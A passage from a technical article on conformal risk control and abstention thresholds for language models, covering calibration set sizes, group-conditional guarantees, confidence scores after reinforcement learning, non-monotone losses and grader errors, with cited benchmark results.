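| unlimited | 2.1 points |

With 200 test prompts, the two sources contribute equally, and an observed rate of 14% or more occurs about one time in nine even when every assumption holds. Operators therefore need a formal test to tell chance from a failed assumption. With a larger test set, they can measure the deployed threshold's error rate more precisely, but this doesn't improve the threshold. If they added 1,000 graded prompts to the calibration set instead, the standard deviation of R would fall to 0.9 points.

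### What random splits have shown

Randomly splitting one benchmark preserves exchangeability, so the results show this variation alone. Gu and colleagues tested 20 such splits with a confident-error budget of 0.10. Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, went over budget on 14 of the 20 splits of the MATH benchmark, with a mean confident-error rate of 0.107. On grade-school arithmetic, it went over on 6 of 20, with a mean of 0.089. With 200 calibration prompts, the Beta distribution predicts about nine of 20. Six is unremarkable, and 14 or more would happen about 3% of the time, which is not alarming when the result is picked from several rows of results.

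The researchers also repeated the analysis after removing a stray marker that had interfered with answer extraction. On MATH, the mean was then 0.100, and nine splits exceeded the budget. On arithmetic, the model now got only 6.2% of the problems wrong. It answered everything in 19 of the 20 splits and never exceeded the budget, because it had too few wrong answers to reach it.

The mean error rate can be within budget even when many splits exceed it. With a stricter budget of 0.03 on MATH, the mean confident-error rate was 0.020. But in ten of the 20 splits the system abstained on every question, which gives an error rate of zero. The other ten splits must therefore have averaged about 0.040, and nine of them exceeded 0.03.

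The cause was a tie among errors at the highest possible confidence. On 35 of 1,300 questions, all 16 chains of reasoning reached the same answer and the grader rejected it, so no threshold could remove these errors. (At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct but written in a form the grader didn't accept.) The budget allowed five errors among 200 calibration prompts, and a calibration set contained about five of these questions on average. The system answered if the draw included at most five of them and stayed silent if it included more.

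Similarly, an abstention rate set on one random sample of questions holds approximately on the rest. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested a system that can stop a model partway through a solution. After each token (a word or part of a word), a small network estimates from the model's internal state how likely the final answer is to be right, and the system abstains once this estimate falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on a random half of the test questions to reach a target abstention rate, then measured the rate on the other half. They did this 20 times for each of five trained networks. The achieved rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average, for each of two models on each of two mathematics benchmarks.

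This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because an abstention rate depends only on the scores, not the grades. The result would be the same if the score had nothing to do with correctness. An average miss of 1.2 points is also consistent with much larger misses in single splits.

### Paying for assurance about one calibration

To have 95% assurance that R itself is at most 0.10, operators have to lower the number of permitted errors until at most 5% of the Beta distribution lies above 0.10. For 199 prompts, this gives a limit of 12, the same as learn-then-test. The true rate then follows Beta(13, 187), whose mean of 0.065 is about a third below the permitted 0.10.

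The price depends on the number of calibration prompts.

| Calibration prompts | Errors allowed, average guarantee | Standard deviation of R under that guarantee | Errors allowed, 95% assurance | Mean of R under 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 4 | 4.2 points | 1 | 4.0% |
| 199 | 19 | 2.1 points | 12 | 6.5% |
| 999 | 99 | 0.9 points | about 84 | about 8.5% |

Halving the spread takes about four times as many graded prompts. The assurance also raises the minimum number of calibration prompts from 9 to 29.

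A guarantee with a nominal confidence of 95% can also hold less often than that in practice. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied a single high-assurance threshold to three small open-weight models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. They set a limit of 0.10 on the selective error rate, with δ = 0.05, and split the questions in half at random 500 times. The error rate on the test half exceeded 0.10 in 9% to 11% of the splits, about twice the nominal 5%. They call the method "conformal risk control", although that name usually refers to the average guarantee.

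Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which makes their error bound loose. That explanation is doubtful because the bound is valid at any sample size, and a looser bound should lead to more caution and fewer violations. Two other causes are more likely. The test halves add their own noise, so the observed rate can exceed 0.10 when the true rate does not. The method also checks 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, without the correction for repeated testing that learn-then-test requires.

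### An average over prompts

Even if the operators knew that R was exactly 0.10, they wouldn't know who receives the errors. Suppose the system gives confident wrong answers to 5% of prompts about general knowledge, which make up 90% of the traffic, and to 55% of prompts about local tax rules, which make up the other 10%. The overall rate is

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10.

The system meets its error budget, yet someone who asks about local taxes gets a wrong answer more than half the time. In a calibration set of 199 prompts, the operators would expect about 9 errors among 179 general prompts and 11 among 20 tax prompts. The risk-control rule uses only the total of 20 errors, regardless of which prompts produced them. A larger calibration set would give a more precise estimate of the overall error rate but would not change the imbalance.

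Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of imbalance in short biographies written by a language model. After claims were filtered with a single threshold, responses about people who were probably rare in the training data were substantially less likely to be free of false claims, a difference that could not be seen from the overall target.

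### Why no method can promise 10% for every prompt

Without further assumptions about the data, only a nearly useless system can guarantee that the probability of a confident wrong answer is at most 0.10 for every prompt. Vovk proved this for candidate sets in 2012. If a method has 90% coverage for each prompt separately, under every possible distribution, then for almost any prompt that is individually rare, it must include each possible answer with probability at least 0.90. That is no better than a set built from random scores. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a corresponding result in 2014 for numerical predictions, where the range of predicted values must have infinite length on average.

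The reasoning is easiest to follow for a system that either answers or abstains. We can compare two worlds for a single prompt, such as a question about parking fines in a small town.

1. In world A, the model usually answers this prompt correctly.
2. World B is identical except that the model always gets this prompt, and a few near-copies of it, wrong. Together they make up one prompt in a million.
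3. A calibration set of 199 prompts misses all of them with a probability of 99.98%. The operators therefore see the same data in both worlds and choose the same threshold.
4. The bound has to hold in world B, where every answer to this prompt is an error. The system may therefore answer it with a probability of at most 0.10.
5. Because the data look the same in world A, the system can answer the prompt there with a probability of at most 0.1002, although its answer would usually be right.

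Since the same argument applies to every rare prompt, the system has to abstain on about 90% of them. Prompts that many users type word for word are an exception, because the calibration set can contain enough copies to measure their error rate. The argument also fails if we assume that similar prompts have similar error rates, because that rules out world B. Cherian and colleagues likewise call exact conditional guarantees impossible "without strong distributional assumptions". The similarity assumption is hard to defend for language models, because a model can give the correct parking fines for one town and made-up ones for the next.

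In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani examined a weaker requirement, that the bound hold for every group of prompts above a certain size, however the group is defined. For groups that make up at least a tenth of the traffic, operators can meet this requirement by cutting the overall budget from 0.10 to 0.01, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.10. Barber and her colleagues showed that no method can do essentially better if it has to work for every distribution and every such group. In the running example, a budget of 0.01 means a threshold of 0.90, at which the system answers 60 of 199 prompts.

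### One threshold for each group

The problem is manageable if the operators name the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the operators can calibrate separately for each one.

1. Before looking at any grades, the operators define groups by something they can observe in a new prompt, such as its topic, language or length.
2. They sort the calibration prompts into these groups.
3. They apply the usual rule within each group and obtain one threshold per group.
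4. They assign each new prompt to its group and use that group's threshold.

This works because prompts that are exchangeable overall are also exchangeable within a group, so the average guarantee holds in each group separately. In the tax example, the threshold for tax prompts rises until at most about 10% of them receive a confident wrong answer, and the threshold for general prompts can fall. The overall rate stays at or below 10% even if tax prompts become more common, as long as nothing changes within each group.

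Service can still be unequal when error rates are equal. If the confidence score separates right from wrong tax answers poorly, the system can stay within the error budget only by abstaining on most tax prompts. Users who used to get wrong answers then get few answers. That is probably better when a human can take over, but it may still put these users at a disadvantage.

The operators also have to think of the groups. If they notice a high error rate on tax questions in the graded data and create a group for them, they have used the grades to choose the group, so they need fresh prompts to calibrate it. Within the tax group, the guarantee again holds only on average, so the error rate on inheritance tax questions could still be much higher than on the rest.

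### Overlapping groups

Sorting prompts into separate bins fails when one prompt belongs to several groups. A medical question can concern both a medication and a rare disease, and a bin for every combination would soon be nearly empty. Cherian and colleagues handle this by extending a procedure that Gibbs and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from the observation that an error rate of α at every prompt is the same as the condition

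E[f(X) · (error − α)] = 0 for every function f of the prompt X,

where "error" is 1 if the filtered response still contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. Each f is a way of weighting prompts. The condition is unattainable for all functions at once but attainable for a short list. If f is 1 for prompts in a group and 0 elsewhere, the condition fixes the error rate within that group.

To satisfy it for a chosen list of groups, the procedure replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the prompt.

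1. For each calibration response, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, as in ordinary claim filtering.
2. Predict this value from the prompt's groups, by adding up one contribution for each group the prompt belongs to.
3. Choose the contributions by quantile regression. At a budget of 0.10, this penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. In the best fit, no change to any group's contribution can reduce the total penalty, and this happens when about 90% of the responses in each group have predictions high enough to be safe.
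4. Include the new prompt in the fit, with trial values in place of its unknown safe threshold. This treats it like the calibration prompts, which the exchangeability argument requires.
5. Use the resulting threshold to filter the new response.

If a single group contains all prompts, this reduces to the ordinary method. The guarantee is exact after some randomisation, but it still averages over calibration sets.

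Cherian and colleagues tested their methods on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 2,354 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts in each of 100 splits. At a budget of 0.10, filtering with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept only 24% of the claims on average. A score that combined four measures of confidence, with weights trained to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

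They therefore also let the error budget vary from prompt to prompt. The system picks a level at which it can keep at least 70% of the claims and reports this level to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole response, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed frequencies. The theory also applies within groups, so among questions on one medical topic, responses labelled 70% to 80% should be free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. However, the system no longer keeps the error rate below a limit the operator chose. It reports the rate to users, and a patient has to decide what to do with a medical answer that has a 37% chance of containing a false claim.

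### A hierarchy of groups

Another way to handle sparse groups is to fall back on larger ones. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree, with all prompts at the top, subjects below them, and easy, medium and hard questions within each subject. The operators want 95% assurance that the selective error rate is at most 0.10 in every group at the same time.

1. They divide δ by the number of groups. With five groups and δ = 0.05, each group gets 0.01, so the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, 0.05.
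2. Starting with the smallest groups, they look for the most permissive threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate is at most 0.10. With k errors among n answered prompts, the bound is a high quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k), the same family of distributions as before.
3. They set aside the calibration prompts that a small group's threshold would answer, and calibrate the larger group only on the remainder. New prompts will reach the larger group only if the smaller one has turned them down, and these are usually harder.
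4. For a new prompt, the system tries the threshold of the smallest group first, then that of the next larger one, and abstains if none accepts the answer.

The table compares this with a single threshold on ARC Challenge, over 500 random splits.

| Model | Answer rate, single → hierarchy | Selective error rate, single → hierarchy | Splits over budget, single → hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
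| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

The hierarchy eliminates observed violations for two of the models, but their error rates are about 2%, far below the 10% limit. A single threshold that strict would also rarely let the error rate exceed 10%, so the lack of violations alone doesn't show that the groups helped. For Qwen3-4B, dividing δ accounts for about 11 of the 37 percentage points of lost answers. Salem and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to calibrating the larger groups on leftover prompts.

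Their experiment with a changed mix of questions is better evidence for groups. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix with 50% hard questions and only 17% easy ones. The single threshold exceeded the budget in 47% of the splits for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels, without any hierarchy, reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11% respectively.

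The experiment counts a question as hard if the model's own confidence in its answer is low, so the groups are based on the same score that the threshold uses. Because this grouping could have produced the effect, Salem and colleagues repeated the test with a difficulty rating from a different model. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of the splits, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%, so the original grouping is unlikely to explain the effect.

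The experiments provide much less evidence about groups that matter to users, such as subjects. ARC Challenge has only one subject label. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has many subjects, the models abstained on nearly everything at the same budget, and for Llama the worst group still exceeded the budget by 1.4 percentage points. The tested version of the method also uses the same calibration prompts at every level of the tree, which slightly weakens the formal guarantee. A version that reserves separate prompts for each level has an exact guarantee, but with it the models answered 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions on ARC Challenge.

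### What small groups cost

The tax group has about 20 prompts in a calibration set of 199. The average guarantee allows one confident error among them, and the group's true rate then follows Beta(2, 19). That rate averages just under 0.10 but has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.21. A separate threshold therefore protects these users on average over many calibrations, but the operators run only one, and it may leave the group's true rate well above that average.

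At 95% assurance, the group gets no answers, because its 20 prompts are fewer than the minimum of 29. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration prompts and use the larger group's threshold for its members. But 30 is too few once the operators divide δ among the groups. With five groups, each needs at least 44 answered prompts without an error, and with 100 groups, each needs at least 73.

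The number of calibration prompts a system needs before it answers many questions depends on the model and the score. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama on small samples from ARC Challenge alone, the system answered no questions with 25 prompts, 28% with 50, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. This test had a single group, which used the whole δ. The average guarantee is less demanding. On the hardest MATH problems, Gu and colleagues obtained answer rates of 38% with 10 calibration prompts, 50% with 20 and 55% with 200. With 10 prompts, however, a quarter of the splits produced a system that never answered.

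Operators can reduce the amount of grading by choosing which prompts to grade. A guarantee for each group requires exchangeability only within that group, so the calibration set needn't reflect the overall mix of prompts. If operators sampled at random from all prompts, they would have to grade about 1,990 to collect 199 tax prompts. If they can recognise tax prompts in the log, they can draw 199 of them at random and grade only those.

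## What is assumed about confidence and error

Exchangeability makes the graded prompts a fair sample of the new ones, but it doesn't ensure that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Discussions of confidence and error often run together four claims that can be true or false separately:

- Calibrated probabilities: scores match the frequency of right answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this as P(Ŷ = Y | confidence = p) = p, where Ŷ is the model's answer and Y the correct one.
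- Ranking: answers with higher scores are wrong less often, whatever the scores are as numbers.
- Monotone loss: the quantity under control never rises when the operators raise the threshold.
- Stable relation: scores and errors go together among new prompts as they did in the calibration set.

Calibrated probabilities also rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, unless every answer has the same score. Apart from this, none of these claims follows from the others. The table shows which claims each method depends on.

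| Method | Calibrated probabilities | Ranking | Monotone loss | Stable relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the stated probability, without graded prompts | needed | follows from calibration | not needed | calibration must hold for new prompts |
| Split conformal prediction | not needed | only for small sets | true by construction | needed |
| Conformal risk control | not needed | only for a high answer rate | needed | needed |
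| Learn-then-test | not needed | only for a high answer rate | not needed | needed |
| Stability-based control of the selective error rate | not needed | needed for a tight bound | not needed | needed |

### Reading the score as a probability

If scores were calibrated probabilities, nobody would need a calibration set. Operators who wanted at least nine in ten answers to be right could let the system answer whenever its score was 0.90 or more. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to responses with several claims. Each claim gets a score for the chance that it is true if all earlier claims are, and the product of the scores is the chance that the whole response is true. Ten claims at 0.99 each give 0.904, which would just meet an error budget of 0.10. But this requires every score to be calibrated given all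 the scores before it. Emmenegger and colleagues consider that unrealistic, so they choose the threshold from graded data instead.

The scores that developers use can be far from probabilities. When Gu and colleagues applied a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to their vote-share score, the confident-error rate ranged from 4.3% to 9.6%, depending on the model and benchmark. Developers therefore need to grade some answers to find out what error rate a vote share of 0.5 corresponds to.

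Another approach is to state the threshold in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 training checkpoints of four small open models. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below the threshold. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt also told them how likely their answer was to be right. A poor sense of their own accuracy therefore does not fully explain the result, because they also failed to compare a given number with the threshold. The methods in the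 earlier sections make this comparison with a few lines of code.

### A useless score with a valid guarantee

Conformal risk control does not require a confidence score to be a calibrated probability or to rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose the operators of the example system replace its confidence score with a random number. The model still gets 52 of the 199 calibration prompts wrong, and the rule still allows 19 confident errors. The operators raise the threshold until only 19 wrong answers remain above it, which also removes right answers at the same rate. The system then answers about 75 of the 199 prompts, compared with 138 when it used the real score. About a quarter of its answers are wrong, the same share as without any threshold.

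The guarantee is still valid, because fewer than 10% of all prompts receive a wrong answer. With a stricter budget of 0.02, the rule allows three confident errors, and the system answers only about 14 prompts in 199. In general, a score unrelated to correctness gives an answer rate of about α/(1−p), where p is the model's accuracy without abstention. At a budget of 0.02, a model that is right half the time would answer about 4% of prompts.

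In claim filtering, a poor score leads to empty responses. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on open-weight models that had a reference text to draw on. They found that at high factuality targets, many filtered responses had little or no content left. Suppose 90 of 100 filtered responses contain no false claim, but 30 of those 90 are empty. Empty responses count as factual, so the system meets a budget of 0.10, but only 60 of the 70 non-empty responses (86%) are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty responses and the factuality of those responses separately.

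In the same study, small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed language models asked to rate the claim, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### How much accuracy abstention can add

Ranking determines how useful the system is, and Gu and colleagues measure it with the separation gap. Let S_cor be the share of correct answers that score above the threshold and S_err the share of wrong answers that do. The gap is

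Δ = S_cor − S_err.

This quantity is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Here the "test" is whether an answer clears the threshold. The gain in accuracy from abstaining can be derived in four steps.

1. Among all prompts, a share p · S_cor receives a right answer above the threshold, and a share (1−p) · S_err receives a wrong one.
2. The accuracy of the answers given is therefore A = p · S_cor / (p · S_cor + (1−p) · S_err).
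3. Subtracting p and putting everything over the same denominator gives the numerator p · (S_cor − p · S_cor − (1−p) · S_err), which simplifies to p(1−p)Δ.
4. Replacing S_err by S_cor − Δ turns the denominator into S_cor − (1−p)Δ.

The result is

A − p = p(1−p)Δ / (S_cor − (1−p)Δ).

Suppose a model is right on 70% of prompts, and 80% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones score above the threshold. The gap between those two rates is 0.6, so the gain in accuracy is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.126/0.62, or about 0.20. Accuracy rises from 0.70 on all prompts to about 0.90 on the ones the system answers. The denominator, 0.62, is the share of prompts it answers. The confident-error rate, measured over all prompts, is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

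If the gap is zero, abstention does not change accuracy. If it is negative, the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so the remaining answers are less accurate than the model's average. This can happen on a topic where the model gives a common wrong answer with high confidence and the correct answer with low confidence. Risk control would still keep the confident-error rate below its limit.

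The factor p(1−p) means that abstention can improve accuracy only slightly when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Gu and colleagues observed this when accuracy was high. At a budget of 0.10, abstention raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH problems from 53% to 83%, but it added less than three points for a small DeepSeek model that already got 87% of grade-school arithmetic right. The researchers predicted similar gains, of 28 and three points, from the calibration set alone. The formula is an identity and cannot be wrong, so this agreement shows only that two random parts of one benchmark resemble each other.

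A positive gap at one threshold also doesn't mean that a stricter threshold is better. For accuracy to keep rising, each increase has to remove a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. This is the case in the example system:

| Threshold | Right answers above it | Wrong answers above it | Gap | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 63% | 0.28 | 80% |
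| 0.57 | 81% | 37% | 0.44 | 86% |
| 0.68 | 72% | 23% | 0.49 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 13% | 0.43 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 98% |

The gap peaks at 0.68, but accuracy keeps rising beyond that point because accuracy depends on the ratio of S_err to S_cor, not their difference. Operators who pick the threshold with the largest gap are therefore choosing a tradeoff between accuracy and answer rate that may not be the one they want.

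The gap is more directly informative about the answer rate. At a confident-error rate R, the system answers a share R/(1−p) + pΔ of all prompts. The first term is the share it would answer with a useless score, and the second is the share that ranking adds. In the worked example, these are 0.20 and 0.42.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Unless the system abstains on every prompt, it cannot meet an error budget lower than the share of prompts that receive a wrong answer with the highest possible score. If that share is 6%, the operators can either accept a confident-error rate of at least 6% or have the system abstain on everything.

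Gu and colleagues saw this with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark. At a budget of 0.05, the system abstained on every question in every split, however many calibration prompts it had, because all 16 chains of reasoning agreed on a wrong answer too often to meet the budget. At 0.10, it abstained on every question in five of the 20 splits. In the other 15, it answered about a third of the questions and got 32% of those wrong, so the confident-error rate averaged nearly 0.11. The average across all 20 splits stayed within budget only because the five splits with no answers had no errors.

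The floor depends on the score as well as on the model. When all 16 chains agree, the winning answer has a vote share of 1 however the system weights the chains, so vote share can't separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones. A score from outside the vote, such as a second model's rating of the winning answer, could still do so, but it would have its own floor if the second model made the same mistakes as the first.

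Chains can also agree by accident because of the set-up. Qwen3-1.7B, another of the tested models, had a limit of 4,096 tokens per chain on MATH. When a chain reached the limit before finishing, the software sometimes took the last number in the text as the answer. For 37% of the questions the system got wrong at a budget of 0.10, the winning answer came mostly from unfinished chains that happened to end on the same number. A longer limit might remove many of these errors, and no choice of threshold could remove them as selectively.

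Too few calibration prompts have the same effect as a floor. Even with no confident errors in the calibration set, the rule requires (0 + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, so the number of prompts n must be at least 1/α − 1. This is 9 prompts for a budget α of 0.10, 19 for 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With fewer, the system has to abstain on everything. Just above the minimum, a single confident error is enough to raise the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH problems with a budget of 0.05. With 15 calibration prompts, the system gave no answers. With 20, it still gave none in half of the splits, and the average answer rate was 22%. With 200, the average rose to 45%.

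### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Reasoning models put more of their answers at the top of the confidence scale. Developers train most of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces many solutions and a program rewards those whose final answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains why this harms calibration. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training keeps it accurate.

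*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident and notes that confidently wrong answers pass the filters meant to catch them. But overconfidence alone would not invalidate a threshold chosen on graded prompts. If operators calibrate after training, a change that keeps the answers in the same order only moves the threshold, as with the halved scores in the first section. Moon cites earlier work in which much of the apparent miscalibration after training on human feedback disappeared once researchers adjusted the temperature, a single parameter that spreads out or sharpens the model's probabilities.

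Compressing confidence into a few values is more harmful. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, this happens in practice to the confidence that a model states in words, which collapses to a handful of distinct values. If most right answers and half of the wrong ones come with "95%", operators have to accept all the answers at that level or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar concentration before reinforcement learning begins. Because the model rarely tries other values, training that rewards good calibration has few examples of them to reinforce. The paper therefore adds an earlier round of supervised training to teach the model to use a wide range of values. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

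The usual way to reward calibration is to subtract a penalty for the distance between stated confidence and outcome. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* gives the formula as

reward = c − λ(c − p)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the stated confidence, and λ here is the weight of the penalty, not a threshold. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right. The expected penalty is smallest when p = q, so the model does best to state its true chance of success. With λ = 1, the expected reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a general version of this result and reports that such training improves calibration where ordinary training harms it.

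A large weight λ can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. With λ = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08 even if the model states its confidence as 40%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* calls the direct method brittle when combined with reasoning and instead uses a ranking objective, which trains the model to give higher confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to end in a right answer. This objective is better suited to thresholding, since risk control does not use the exact probabilities.

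Other kinds of training can also raise confidence. Moon compared successive stages of four open training recipes on multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on human or model preferences than after supervised training alone. The comparison covers only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and does not show whether the ranking of answers got better or worse.

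### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

The selective error rate can rise with the threshold, as the first section showed. For instance, if a stricter threshold removes 50 correct answers and no errors, the rate goes from 10 errors in 100 answers (10%) to 10 in 50 (20%).

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) traces this to the loss for each prompt. A selective error rate of at most α is the same as the condition

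E[answered · (wrong − α)] ≤ 0,

where "answered" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0. With α = 0.10, a wrong answer costs 0.9, a right answer costs −0.1 and an abstention costs nothing. In the example, 10 wrong and 90 right answers add up to 9 − 9 = 0, which just meets the condition. With 40 right answers, the total is 9 − 4 = 5. Each right answer offsets a ninth of a wrong one, and raising the threshold past it takes the offset away.

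The last step in the proof for conformal risk control is that raising the threshold cannot increase the number of confident errors. This step fails for the selective rate.

The rule can then go wrong if, for example, the score is useless. Suppose 12% of answers are wrong at every threshold, so that only a system that never answers can meet a selective limit of 10%. The operators look for any threshold at which the calibration total, plus 0.9 for the new prompt, is at most zero. Nine right answers in a row at the top of the ranking are enough, because their total is −0.9. This happens with probability 0.88⁹, or about 32%. In at least that share of calibrations, the operators would deploy a system whose true selective error rate is 12%, because they search many thresholds and accept one that passes by chance.

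Learn-then-test tests each threshold and limits the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If the strictest threshold on the list lets through 29 calibration answers, it passes only if all 29 are right. With the useless score, this happens with probability 0.88²⁹, or 2.5%, which is within the permitted 5%. If that threshold fails, the search stops.

This creates practical problems. Emmenegger and colleagues object that operators may have no good way to fix the list of thresholds beforehand, because the scores could all lie in a narrow, unknown range. The selective rate is also harder to estimate than the confident-error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes this to the selective rate's random denominator, the number of answered prompts, which changes with the calibration set and the threshold.

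Recent work tries to extend risk control itself to such losses, and the guarantees differ in strength. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* smooths the average loss with the method from the first section, so its guarantee is only asymptotic. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives a bound for a calibration set of fixed size if the operators choose from a finite list of thresholds. The expected loss may exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The paper also proves that this excess cannot in general be avoided without further assumptions.

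The excess can be large with only a few hundred calibration prompts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* gives a formula that bounds the excess for general bounded losses. With 199 calibration prompts and 101 evenly spaced thresholds, the bound is 0.16, so a budget of 0.10 guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 0.26. Lowering the bound to about 0.02 would take about 20,000 prompts. These are worst-case figures, and the excess would probably be much smaller for a typical loss.

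For the selective error rate, the same paper obtains a sharper result by measuring how stable the threshold is. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of prompts by score when the operators leave out one prompt. With 199 calibration prompts and a limit of 0.10, the average of answered · (wrong − 0.10) is at most 0.009 times the expected value of K, or 0.027 if K is 3 on average. Dividing this bound by the answer rate gives the most by which the selective error rate can exceed the limit. For a system that answers 60% of prompts, the selective error rate is at most 0.10 + 0.027/0.60, or about 14.5%.

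K depends on how the score ranks the prompts. If the error rate falls steeply through 10% as the threshold rises, leaving out one prompt barely moves the chosen threshold. But if the error rate stays near 10% over a wide range of thresholds, leaving out one prompt can move the choice from one end of that range to the other. A score that ranks well therefore improves the guarantee here, whereas in ordinary risk control it only raises the answer rate. Operators have to estimate K by resampling their own calibration set, so the final figure is partly an estimate.

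Emmenegger and colleagues face the same difficulty with a system that samples several responses and keeps those above a threshold, because removing one good response can raise the average error of the rest. They replace the loss with an upper bound that never increases as the threshold rises, so the usual proof applies again. In their experiments, this made the system only negligibly more cautious.

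### The part of the relation that must stay the same

No method requires the relation between confidence and error to stay the same in every detail on new prompts. The confident-error rate at a given threshold is the product (1−p) · S_err, so the bound still holds after any change that keeps this product the same. In the earlier example, the rate was 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Suppose new prompts are harder and the model gets half of them wrong, while the same shares of right and wrong answers clear the threshold. The gap is still 0.6, but the confident-error rate rises to 0.10. If the model is instead as accurate as before but 40% of its wrong answers clear the threshold, the rate is 0.12. If accuracy also rises to 85%, the rate returns to 0.06.

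The selective error rate, by contrast, stays constant only if the product of (1−p)/p and S_err/S_cor stays constant. In the case where the changes cancel, with S_cor still at 0.8, the rate falls from 9.7% to 8.1%. Coverage of a candidate set depends only on how often the correct answer's score reaches the threshold.

A high separation gap in the calibration set shows that the score works well on prompts like those already graded, but it is no evidence that the guarantee will hold on other kinds of prompts. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on one benchmark and tested on another, the error rate was in some cases several times the allowed rate.

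### Errors according to whom

The guarantee covers only answers that the grader would mark wrong, so its meaning depends on the grader's mistakes, especially their direction. Suppose a grader accepts one in five wrong answers and never rejects a right one. A measured confident-error rate of 0.10 then corresponds to a true rate of 0.10/0.8, or 0.125. A grader that rejects right answers makes the system too cautious. Such rejections caused most of the unanimous "errors" of Qwen3-14B in the previous section.

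Gu and colleagues found a larger effect in a smaller model. On grade-school arithmetic, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B's majority answers rose from 73% to 91% when the researchers removed the stray marker. The answer-extraction software had caused about two thirds of the apparent errors. With the original extraction, the system answered roughly 80% of the questions at an error budget of 0.10, although answering all of them by majority vote would have stayed within that budget.

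Random mistakes in both directions also tend to make a system cautious. Suppose a grader flips each grade with probability ε, and r is the true selective error rate. The marked rate is then

r + ε(1 − 2r),

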